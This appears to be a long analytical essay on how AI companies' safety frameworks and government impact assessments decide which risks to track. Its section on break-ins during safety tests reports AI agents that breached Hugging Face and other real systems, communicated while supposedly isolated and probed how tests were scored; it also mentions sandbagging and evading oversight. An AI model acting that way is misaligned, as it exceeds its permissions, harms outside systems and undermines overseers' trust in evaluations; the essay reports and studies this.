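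That was the highest score of the twelve. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did give a figure for harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not say how likely such a disaster would have to be before it held a model back. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths would call for a very different decision than a one-in-a-million chance.

| Company | Overall | Known risks | Unknown risks before release | Risk tolerance |
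|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 38% | 0% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 63% | 0% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 7% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 18% | 0% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 43% | 0% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 0% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 13% | 10% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 18% | 7% | 3% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| Naver | 10% | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% | 3% |

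The median overall score is 18%. A low score doesn't prove that a company manages risk badly, because the researchers read only the published frameworks. A company may do more in private, or less than it promised. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the safety document it had committed to. The researchers also scored whether a commitment exists rather than its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold that it had set far too high.

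Other raters disagree about some companies. AI Lab Watch, a website that also counts safety research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI scored the two almost equally. SaferAI disclosed in the study that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework and Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision.

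The benchmark's criteria come largely from older industries, so a low score partly reflects how far AI companies are from working like a bank or a nuclear plant. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and accept that managing AI risk well may require methods that don't exist yet.

### Parts that companies could copy

The study provides a rough check of whether companies do better where an older industry has already worked out a method. For each criterion, the researchers took the best score among the twelve companies, then combined these scores into a "peer ceiling". The ceiling is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Protecting a model from theft has a ceiling of 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse and 38% for measures against loss of control.

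Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow board committees and audits from banking, and security controls from ordinary cybersecurity, while much of risk analysis for AI still has to be invented. But the median scores for governance (20%) and risk analysis (17%) hardly differ, because the typical company hadn't adopted the parts that were easy to borrow either. The scores therefore give little support to the idea that inherited methods shape what companies do well.

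### Looking for risks that aren't on the list

Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA earned their few points for suggesting that testing might reveal new risks. None of the twelve companies described a process for finding new categories of danger before release, such as open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed list of things to look for. Researchers had published methods for this years earlier, so a complete lack of methods can't explain the scores of zero.

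Companies did somewhat better on finding new risks after release. Meta scored 63% because it described regular workshops and threat modelling that could add "entirely new risk domains". However, a new risk enters Meta's process only if a model could help someone carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so a harm that builds up without a planned attack might never qualify.

In its first framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to find and add new kinds of risk, and admitted that its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". The version that SaferAI scored doesn't include the workstream. This suggests that a framework can lack such a commitment because a revision removed it, and not only because the company copied a template that never had one.

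Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has since moved in the other direction. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that the company considers a wide range of risks and keeps assessing whether severe harm might arise in other areas. The framework doesn't specify who does this, how often, or what evidence would justify adding an area. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve companies have a policy for updating their frameworks. So they can add a risk once somebody has noticed it, but most have no set process for finding new risks.

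SaferAI's criteria give little weight to unknown risks. Searching for them before release makes up a fifth of the risk-identification group, or 5% of the total score, and watching for new risks after release adds another 1.25%. A company could do neither and still score almost 94%. The low overall scores are therefore weak evidence that companies neglect unknown risks, and the separate scores for the pre-release search are much better evidence.

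The criterion for known risks is narrow too. The main risks on its checklist are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and autonomous AI research or loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. A company could do well on this criterion without mentioning lost jobs, discrimination or chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, so we can't use the study to judge whether the four on the checklist are the right risks to track.

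The *International AI Safety Report* provides a broader list. Governments started the series after a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). This edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. Even so, it has chapters on eight groups of risk:

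| Usually within a company's framework | Usually outside it |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Cyberattacks | Unreliable systems |
| Loss of control | Effects on the labour market |
| Influence and manipulation, at some companies | Effects on human autonomy |

The frameworks are therefore narrow even compared with a report that deliberately left out many familiar harms. But the report is meant to inform policymakers about AI risks, while a framework helps a company decide whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues also point out that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, are studying the harms they left out, and a framework's short list is likewise reasonable if someone else is addressing the risks it omits.

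### What happened to persuasion

The best evidence of how a company chooses which risks to track is how it has changed its list. OpenAI's first framework, published in late 2023, tracked persuasion, cyberattacks, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the list to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI chose to address persuasion through its rules for users and monitoring after release instead.

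OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already posed by existing technology), and either instant or irreversible in its harm. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria like these, but note that neither company explained why the risks it excluded did not meet them.

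A company that tracks only measurable risks will leave out some harms, however serious, because nobody has a good test for them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because it considered research on them immature. The evidence is less clear for OpenAI. Persuasion might have failed its criteria for other reasons, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly.

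The same revision also added risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI split autonomy into long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the new emphasis on replication and evading safeguards, while others raised concerns about the changes.

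Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The framework covered models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts". The company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. It still called the threshold exploratory in April 2026. The framework also advises against security measures that would substantially slow innovation, because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

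Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list in May 2026, but in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU law. Its harmful manipulation category includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI probably added the category because the EU code requires companies to consider manipulation. In its announcement of the document, OpenAI (2026) said the older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

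In the new document, OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. It sets no tiers for manipulation, saying that it is still working out how to assess this risk and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. So a law can make a company list a risk without making the company measure it.

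OpenAI may be right about monitoring, because a test of one model in isolation would reveal little about the accounts, targets and means of spreading messages that an influence campaign needs. But Google DeepMind has been testing for much the same risk. Whether a risk counts as measurable therefore depends partly on how much a company will spend to measure it.

### The current lists

The table below lists the main risk domains that three leading developers track. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework was the latest published by July.

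| Document | Domains | Main changes since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | March 2025: added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split automated AI research into two levels. February 2026: rewrote the policy. May 2026: revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
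| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, April 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | September 2025: added manipulation. April 2026: merged misalignment with automated research and added lower thresholds |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | April 2025: dropped persuasion |
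| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | New document, with no tiers for manipulation |

Other companies' lists looked similar. Nine of the twelve that SaferAI studied tracked two to four risk domains, and xAI's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

A framework can keep a domain on its list but change which risks within it get the most attention. OpenAI lists all four kinds of CBRN weapon but prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be the most severe. It adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Here, too, the company most thoroughly tests risks that are both severe and possible to examine.

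Companies have also made the wording of some thresholds and commitments less definite. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. In September 2025 the company replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder for outsiders to check. In its final framework, xAI said it "may" do several things that it had said it "would" do in the draft. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, but acknowledge that the changes might reflect either new knowledge or weaker commitments.

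By contrast, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds in April 2026 for harm that is "significant but not severe". They apply to CBRN weapons and misaligned models, but not to manipulation or cyberattacks. One covers a model that understands its surroundings and can get round basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its undermining human control. Google DeepMind (2025) had already said that it aims to treat risks in proportion to their severity. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the lower thresholds but found the new section on governance thin.

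Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was glad to unwind some old requirements that he felt "were distorting our safety efforts". This is insider testimony that a framework's fixed requirements can draw a company's effort towards meeting them. However, he was defending a controversial change that he had pushed for, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults.

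### How four recent harms fit the lists

Frontier safety frameworks are designed to address catastrophes, so a company that leaves a harm out of its framework hasn't necessarily overlooked it. Google DeepMind leaves less severe risks to Google's other safety practices, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A few well-known cases can show where a company's definition of a risk stops, but not how often the frameworks miss something.

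| Harm that surfaced in 2025 or 2026 | Closest domain | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Well |
| Models break into outside systems during tests | Cyberattacks; loss of control | Partly: nobody was using the model as a weapon, and the damage was limited |
| People use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Cyberattacks, for large-scale fraud at Meta | Poorly: most cases hurt one person or a few |
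| Chatbots allegedly encourage delusions and suicide | Harmful manipulation | Poorly: nobody set out to manipulate the user |

The companies anticipated cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups, and most of the twelve had a cyber domain in their frameworks by the time Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence of AI use in real attacks. That evidence comes from the AI companies' own security analyses. Because the companies were looking for this kind of misuse, the evidence may be more complete than the evidence on other harms. For scams and sexual images, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or serious these harms are.

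### Break-ins during safety tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests.

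In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they did.

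The cyber domains already covered the ability involved in the test incidents. The middle tier in OpenAI's document describes a model that can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. But OpenAI describes this tier as help for a small organisation that wants to attack more often, and Google DeepMind also defines its cyber domain as models "assisting" in an attack. In the test incidents, no outsider was using the models to attack anyone.

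The autonomy domains fit better. OpenAI's loss of control category covers models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI applies it to some models that it uses only internally. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment in the April 2025 version. OpenAI had therefore already connected hacking ability with the danger of a model acting on its own.

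OpenAI wrote in its May 2026 framework that, as a security measure, it runs models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with limited outside connections by default. The agents reached Hugging Face about two months later. OpenAI had already thought of the relevant safeguard, so the failure had more to do with carrying it out.

The companies seem to have paid less attention to the danger of the tests themselves. Google DeepMind's examples of risky internal uses include building security infrastructure and automating AI research, but not cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's models treated the real world as a test. Researchers had worried more about the opposite mistake, in which a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use.

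The borrowed biosafety model was well suited to catch this hazard, since laboratory safety levels exist to contain dangerous experiments. A company that followed the laboratory comparison closely would have treated every test of a dangerous ability as something to contain.

The break-ins were far less serious than the disasters the frameworks describe. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. A company could therefore take such a break-in very seriously and still conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold.

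### Lawsuits over delusions and suicide

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued it in June. Tech Policy Press reported that month, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, that the complaints allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The courts haven't established that the chatbot caused these harms, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

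None of the three leading developers had a domain that clearly covered cases in which a user's delusion deepens over months of conversation with a chatbot. Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation comes closest, because it refers to a model that changes someone's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions. But the domain concerns people who misuse a manipulative model to cause harm on a severe scale, and a chatbot may agree too readily with an unwell user without anyone intending harm.

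OpenAI's definition fits less well. It refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples are political campaigns. The document's general definition of severe harm also includes California's test of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, which separate suicides would probably never meet.

Of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, severity is the most obvious obstacle to including harms such as emotional reliance and suicide. The company's 2025 framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a harm that happens to people one at a time can stay off the list even if it is easy to audit. A lack of tests doesn't seem to explain the omission, since OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.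 Suicide is also irreversible, and the companies had enough warning to regard the harm as plausible.

Other company policies covered parts of the problem. OpenAI had rules on how its models should respond to people at risk of suicide, and Anthropic's usage policy deals with harms short of catastrophe. But a usage policy mainly restricts what customers may do, while the lawsuits concern how the chatbot replied. Someone who confides a delusion to a chatbot hasn't broken any rule.

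Listing a risk also changes what a company has promised to do about it. Under its governance framework, OpenAI won't release a model while a tracked risk is above an acceptable level, and an internal safety group advises on the decision. Safety tests outside the framework can also influence a release, but OpenAI hasn't publicly committed to the same procedure for them.

The lawsuits could still affect the list. OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents is broad, and the company may learn of an incident from a user, a regulator or the press. OpenAI also reviews the governance framework at least once a year, considering changes in the law and incidents elsewhere in the industry. A court ruling or a new law on chatbots could therefore put this harm on the list, much as the EU code appears to have done for manipulation.

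## Whether the template or something else explains the pattern

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) wrote little about long waits when it assessed its visa software, and OpenAI's frameworks don't track users' emotional reliance on chatbots. A template could explain either omission, but so could other factors. The people responsible may have thought other risks were worse, or found the neglected risk hard to measure. The law may have determined which risks they assessed. Their organisation may have had something to lose by examining the risk, or nobody involved may have known enough to raise it.

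### What each explanation would lead us to expect

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Attention follows expert opinion about which risks are worst | Grave risks get little attention |
| Measurement | The same harms are missing from borrowed forms and from lists written from scratch | Harms that are easy to count are missing too |
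| Law | Headings match legal categories and change when the law does | Interests that the law protects are missing |
| Cost | Organisations leave out findings that could delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit | People with nothing to lose leave out the same harms |
| Staff | Lawyers and engineers record different harms on the same form | New staff record what the old staff did |
| Template | Gaps match those of the older form and close when the form changes | Forms with different origins have the same gaps |

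Several of these explanations can be true at once, but a single case can sometimes rule one out. Visa waits are easy to measure, since applicants on Reddit quoted posted processing times to each other in days, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why IRCC wrote so little about them. The department may have avoided the subject because it had presented faster processing as a benefit of the software, and an entry about longer waits would have weakened its case.

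For emotional reliance, the main obstacle was probably OpenAI's definition of severe harm rather than a lack of tests. That definition is part of OpenAI's template, so the severity and template explanations are hard to separate in this case.

The students in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* named accuracy, privacy and bias as concerns before they had seen a form, so the template cannot explain those answers. Commercial pressure cannot explain them either, because the students had no product launch to protect.

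### Three theories about copied forms

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field become more alike. Governments and powerful partners can force them to adopt a practice. Managers who don't know what works may imitate an organisation that looks successful. People with the same professional training bring the same methods to each new employer.

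All three pressures are easy to find in AI assessment. EU law requires organisations to complete DPIAs. OpenAI published a frontier safety framework within months of Anthropic's, when nobody could know whether such frameworks worked, so imitation may have played a part. Privacy officers who take charge of AI often reuse their privacy process.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can become more alike without getting better at their work. A form might spread because it looks respectable, whether or not it catches harms. But their theory is about why forms resemble each other. It doesn't predict which harms will be missing from them, since organisations could copy a good form as readily as a bad one.

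Lauren Edelman's work on how American employers responded to laws against discrimination is more specific about what happens after an organisation adopts a procedure. Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) summarises her account. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so employers decided for themselves. They opened human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training courses. Managers came to discuss the law in terms of litigation risk and the business benefits of diversity. Eventually judges accepted the offices and courses as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, even if the workplace was no fairer.

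Something similar has begun to happen with frontier AI. California's legislature described AI companies' own safety frameworks as best practice, then required the largest developers to have one and let them set their own thresholds.

Edelman's theory suggests that companies will pay most attention to harms that also threaten the business. Selbst cites research by Ari Waldman, who found that companies took data security more seriously than consumers' privacy because security had a clearer effect on profits. If so, an AI assessment could list mostly security risks even if nobody had copied it from a privacy form.

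Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, studied the effects of auditing itself. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch every operation or lesson, so they tend to check whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own work. This gives the organisation a reason to produce things an auditor can check. For example, a hospital might keep flawless records of its complaints procedure even though patients find the procedure useless.

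*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for AI auditors, has eight public categories. Another category, covering overreliance on AI, loss of skills and loss of meaningful human control, remains internal until Eticas has worked out how to put it into practice. Waiting may be sensible, since an auditor can do little with a category that has no method. But a company working from the public categories could overlook loss of skills because Eticas has no way to audit it yet, rather than because of a borrowed template.

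### Selbst's argument about institutions

Selbst applied these ideas to algorithmic impact assessments at private companies. In his account, the assessments are meant both to make developers think about social harms early enough to prevent them and to produce records that regulators and the public can learn from.

Selbst expected companies to undermine the preventive goal. Usually only the developer knows enough about a system to assess it, so the law has to leave the developer some discretion. A company that wants to avoid liability can use that discretion to do the minimum. He concluded that assessments would improve system design only at organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance".

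The records could still be useful, because regulators don't need every company to cooperate. Suppose 100 companies assess their hiring tools and 60 write nothing of value. If the other 40 explain their choices honestly, a regulator might discover that one popular source of training data repeatedly causes problems. Selbst also hoped that companies with higher standards would gradually lead the rest of the industry to raise theirs, which is a more optimistic use of DiMaggio and Powell's idea.

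Template design still matters for Selbst, particularly for the records. He wanted open questions, because an official who ticks "yes" for personal data reveals nothing about why the system needs it or what might go wrong. So he thought the environmental and data protection models suited his two goals better than Canada's questionnaire. This counts against the view that borrowing narrows attention, since the questionnaire was the one written specifically for automated decisions.

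He illustrates the danger of closed questions with a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. They imagined an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into food, then used existing audit methods to show that it was fair, accountable and transparent. An auditor who checks only whether the algorithm selects people fairly is never prompted to object to its purpose.

IRCC's later work-permit assessment supports Selbst's broader point that institutions tend to reinterpret policies to suit their main mission. Selbst was writing about companies, but he noted that public agencies do this too. In the IRCC assessment, officials could have discussed late permits in their answers to the open questions, but they mostly repeated a stock sentence. A department whose job is to process applications could easily come to see delay as a problem that software solves.

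Few algorithmic assessments existed in 2021, so Selbst drew his evidence mainly from employment law, privacy law and research on ethics staff at technology companies. His article is therefore a well-supported prediction of how institutions will affect assessments, but it doesn't measure how much of a gap comes from the institution and how much from the form.

### What happened when Canada changed its rules

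Canada amended its directive on automated decisions in April 2023, which allows a rough comparison of assessments before and after. In a consultation report for the amendment, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Treasury Board staff Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five published assessments since the directive took effect in 2019. They attributed the low number to the pandemic, a rule that exempted systems from before April 2020, and possibly some departments' not having heard of the directive.

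Their review found other gaps. The directive didn't cover tools that affected the government's own employees. It required departments to test data for bias but not the model itself, and it didn't properly address whether automation was justified. Journalists, academics and ministers' offices had already raised concerns about the directive's scope, and revelations about the use of AI in government hiring added to the pressure.

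*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the amendments extended the directive to internal services and required departments to publish their assessments and the findings of peer reviews before launch. In February 2024 the Treasury Board Secretariat published an assessment of a staffing pilot called Knockri on the Open Government Portal. The defence department had earlier decided that a hiring application didn't need an assessment. The directive's wider scope may explain why the two acted differently, but the secretariat also runs the directive and had good reason to set an example.

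After the 2023 changes, the directive still covers administrative decisions, which Bitar and colleagues define as those affecting someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". They describe the directive as rooted in principles of administrative law, such as procedural fairness. IRCC still marks assessments as "not required" for several tools that only sort applications into queues. This fits the legal explanation well, because a hiring tool became visible when the rules changed to include employees, while queues remained invisible under the same definition of a decision.

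The update to the form added questions based on Gender-Based Analysis Plus, a Canadian government method for studying how policies affect people differently depending on gender, age, disability, ethnicity, economic status, language, religion and other characteristics. The World Privacy Forum describes a later case in which IRCC published this analysis alongside the assessment of a tool it had built to sort work-permit applications from young people in an international exchange programme. Immigration lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

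Das and colleagues found that IRCC's 2022 assessment of its visitor visa software discussed bias testing by gender but did not substantially address nationality. The later document recorded the role of country of origin, so the new questions may have widened what the department wrote down.

The programmes differ, however, and nationality may be a more obvious topic in a youth exchange scheme. Lawyers had also asked for the gender-based analyses behind earlier immigration assessments, mostly without success. Will Tao, a lawyer who has criticised the assessment process, called publication of the new one "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". If the earlier analyses existed, officials may have noticed the same things before without publishing them, and the change in 2023 may have affected what the department disclosed more than what it noticed.

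The people doing the assessments changed as well. Benoit Deshaies, who co-wrote the consultation report, told the World Privacy Forum that IT departments had often run the early assessments, and that technical staff may be ill-equipped to judge effects on human rights. His colleague Dawn Hall said IRCC's assessments had improved since the department began involving people from more disciplines. Both officials oversee the process, and neither offered a measure of quality. The form, the staff and the secretariat's advice all changed over the same few years, so even a clear improvement wouldn't show which change caused it.

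Canada could fairly cheaply separate the effect of the form from the effect of the team completing it. The secretariat could give two similar teams the same description of a system, with one team answering the current questions and the other the 2022 version. It could then repeat the exercise with two different kinds of team using the same form. At present, wider participation is mostly optional. The Government of Canada's guidance on peer review recommends involving people from affected groups "where possible".

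### San José residents discuss a camera pilot

In San José, California, the main change was who took part. In July 2023 the city council asked staff to find out whether computer vision could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise objects including potholes, blocked bicycle lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

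The city's digital privacy office worked with a team from Data & Society to let community groups assess the pilot. According to Young and Kneese, many of the residents who took part worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately contacted organisations representing homeless people. Residents feared that officials would use the software to punish people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or access to services.

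Residents then went well beyond the cameras, discussing high rents, long waiting lists for shelters, mental health and whether the city was doing enough to stop people losing their homes. A technical review could have found that the software recognised tents with 99% accuracy without covering any of these issues. Nobody gave city staff a standard form to complete for comparison, but the concerns more likely came from residents' knowledge of local housing than from a heading in a template.

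The case also complicates the idea that privacy staff see only privacy risks. A privacy office helped organise a process in which people discussed rents and shelters. The office contributed access to the project and a willingness to invite others, which may be more useful than expertise in every possible harm.

The city's response depended on outside pressure. While the assessment was in progress, *The Guardian* reported on the pilot and raised many of the same concerns. After the public reaction, the city shifted its focus from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese acknowledge that the newspaper did more than the assessment to get the city to respond. The city already had a way to hear residents' concerns, so a better list of questions would probably have mattered less than the article did.

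City staff told Young and Kneese that an earlier, public assessment might have answered some of the points in the article. The chance to avoid the embarrassment would have given the city a selfish reason to listen, which is the kind of reason Edelman's and Selbst's work suggests an organisation would find persuasive.

### Which risks government documents cover

Individual cases can't show whether familiar risks get more attention in general. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents about AI that were last active between January 2020 and January 2026, including laws, proposed laws and executive actions. For each document, they recorded which of 24 kinds of risk it mentioned and which it set out clear measures to deal with.

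| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures | Detailed share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 | 45% |
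| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1 | 11% |

No document mentioned the welfare or rights of AI systems. Hung and colleagues suggest that privacy and security get more attention because they fit established regulatory categories, while risks from interacting agents lack such a "template". The counts support this explanation for which risks get mentioned, but less so for how much detail they get, because documents that mention security or privacy usually say little about what to do. Legislators may mention a familiar risk out of habit.

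Environmental harm is a bigger problem for the template explanation. Environmental impact assessment is the oldest and best-known procedure in this family, with half a century of methods and court cases. If a familiar template were enough to get a risk noticed, many of the AI documents should mention environmental harm. Only 38 of the 684 do, and two contain detailed measures. This may be partly because general environmental law already covers data centres and power stations, and the study's archive mostly excludes general laws.

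The same archive makes it hard to test whether governments concentrate on the worst risks. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. In every broad area of risk, fewer than 30% of the documents mention that sector, and only 20% of those about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation do. These low figures may not mean that governments neglect the sector, because banks already have to follow many rules that don't mention AI.

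For some other risks, attention does follow expert concern. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that the experts were increasingly worried about competitive pressure and gaps in governance. Federal documents often mention both, with 251 discussing competitive dynamics and 267 governance failure. But only 41 of the 251 contain detailed measures on competition, perhaps because no single agency or company is responsible for a race between developers.

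Hung and colleagues offer further explanations that don't involve forms. Many economic risks involve political disagreements about who should gain and who should lose. Officials may also be avoiding overlap with existing laws, or being careful about technology they don't fully understand. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which maps about 1,000 documents from the same archive, finds much the same pattern and adds that some topics are more mature in policy debates.

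An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The project chose it after comparing several models with human reviewers on six documents. The project warns that AI classifiers tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance language, so the count for governance failure may be too high. Such errors would not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 332 documents on security and nine on interacting agents.

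### Lists that nobody adapted from a form

Most government documents come from some legal tradition, so they make a poor control group. Research papers that list AI risks make a better one, because many of the researchers were free to organise the subject however they liked. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects such lists. The 2026 version covers 74 documents (59 articles, preprints or conference papers and 15 reports), which together contain 1,725 risks or categories of risk.

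Researchers neglected some of the same topics as governments. Only 7% of the lists include risks from interacting agents, and 3% include AI welfare. A borrowed compliance form can't explain much of this neglect, so the topics' novelty or difficulty is a more likely reason. Most of the lists date from after 2020, but many still predate the spread of AI agents.

The research lists mention interacting agents more often than the federal documents, where the share is 1.3%. Regulatory categories may not explain the difference, because someone listing AI risks will naturally cover more of them than someone drafting a bill about, say, flood forecasting. A fairer test would compare the lists with government documents that also try to cover every risk.

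*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* comes closer to such a test by comparing frameworks. Bias, privacy and security have the broadest coverage, while only frameworks written specifically for AI agents cover the risks of agents well. This pattern fits the template explanation. But people who write a framework for agents must have noticed those risks before they wrote it. The comparison shows that new risks often need new headings, but it can't show that the old headings stopped anyone from seeing those risks.

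### The case for borrowing

A government that designs a new form must also find people to complete it and someone to enforce it, and the DPIA already had both. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessment is better suited to many harms, but nobody has to do one until December 2027. From 2018 until then, the DPIA, a privacy form, will have been the main compulsory assessment for much of the AI used in Europe.

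Borrowing a template doesn't guarantee speed, though. The AI Act follows product-safety law closely, yet the standards bodies took more than three years to publish the first harmonised standard for it.

A common form also makes it easier to compare assessments. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) cites a review of 38 methods for assessing AI. Some focus on biased algorithms and others on broad ethical questions. Some require publication, while others serve only internal compliance. If two companies use different methods and report different harms, a regulator can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the systems or the methods.

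Skoric and colleagues worry, as Selbst does, that developers will put their own interests first. They propose a stricter process template that would leave developers less discretion. They drew criteria for it from privacy, environmental, health and human rights assessments, and from recent work on AI. The criteria cover the values behind an assessment, the rules for doing it, the method, the involvement of affected people and outside oversight.

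Some of the practices that the literature review found in older fields would widen an AI assessment. Human rights practice requires assessors to consider the full scope of a project's effects and to address them according to severity. Criteria for environmental assessment include public participation and long-term improvements in the environment. A company that copied these parts would have to examine a wider range of effects than one that copied a list of data risks. The proposal is based on a review of the literature, so it is not yet known how many more harms assessors would find.

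Older fields can also pass on lessons that people had to fight for, such as the attention to environmental justice that followed years of lawsuits. Their methods can also reveal gaps in a newer field. SaferAI scored frontier safety frameworks against criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and banking, and found that most of them contain no commitment to search for unknown risks before release. Someone who used only the companies' own lists of dangers might never have looked for such a commitment.

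The companies took the idea of thresholds from aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI drew on the same industries but also took their practice of searching for hazards that nobody has listed yet. The origin of the companies' frameworks therefore can't explain why they lack such a search. The companies chose which parts to copy, and a search for unknown risks is one of the parts most likely to turn up a reason to delay a release.
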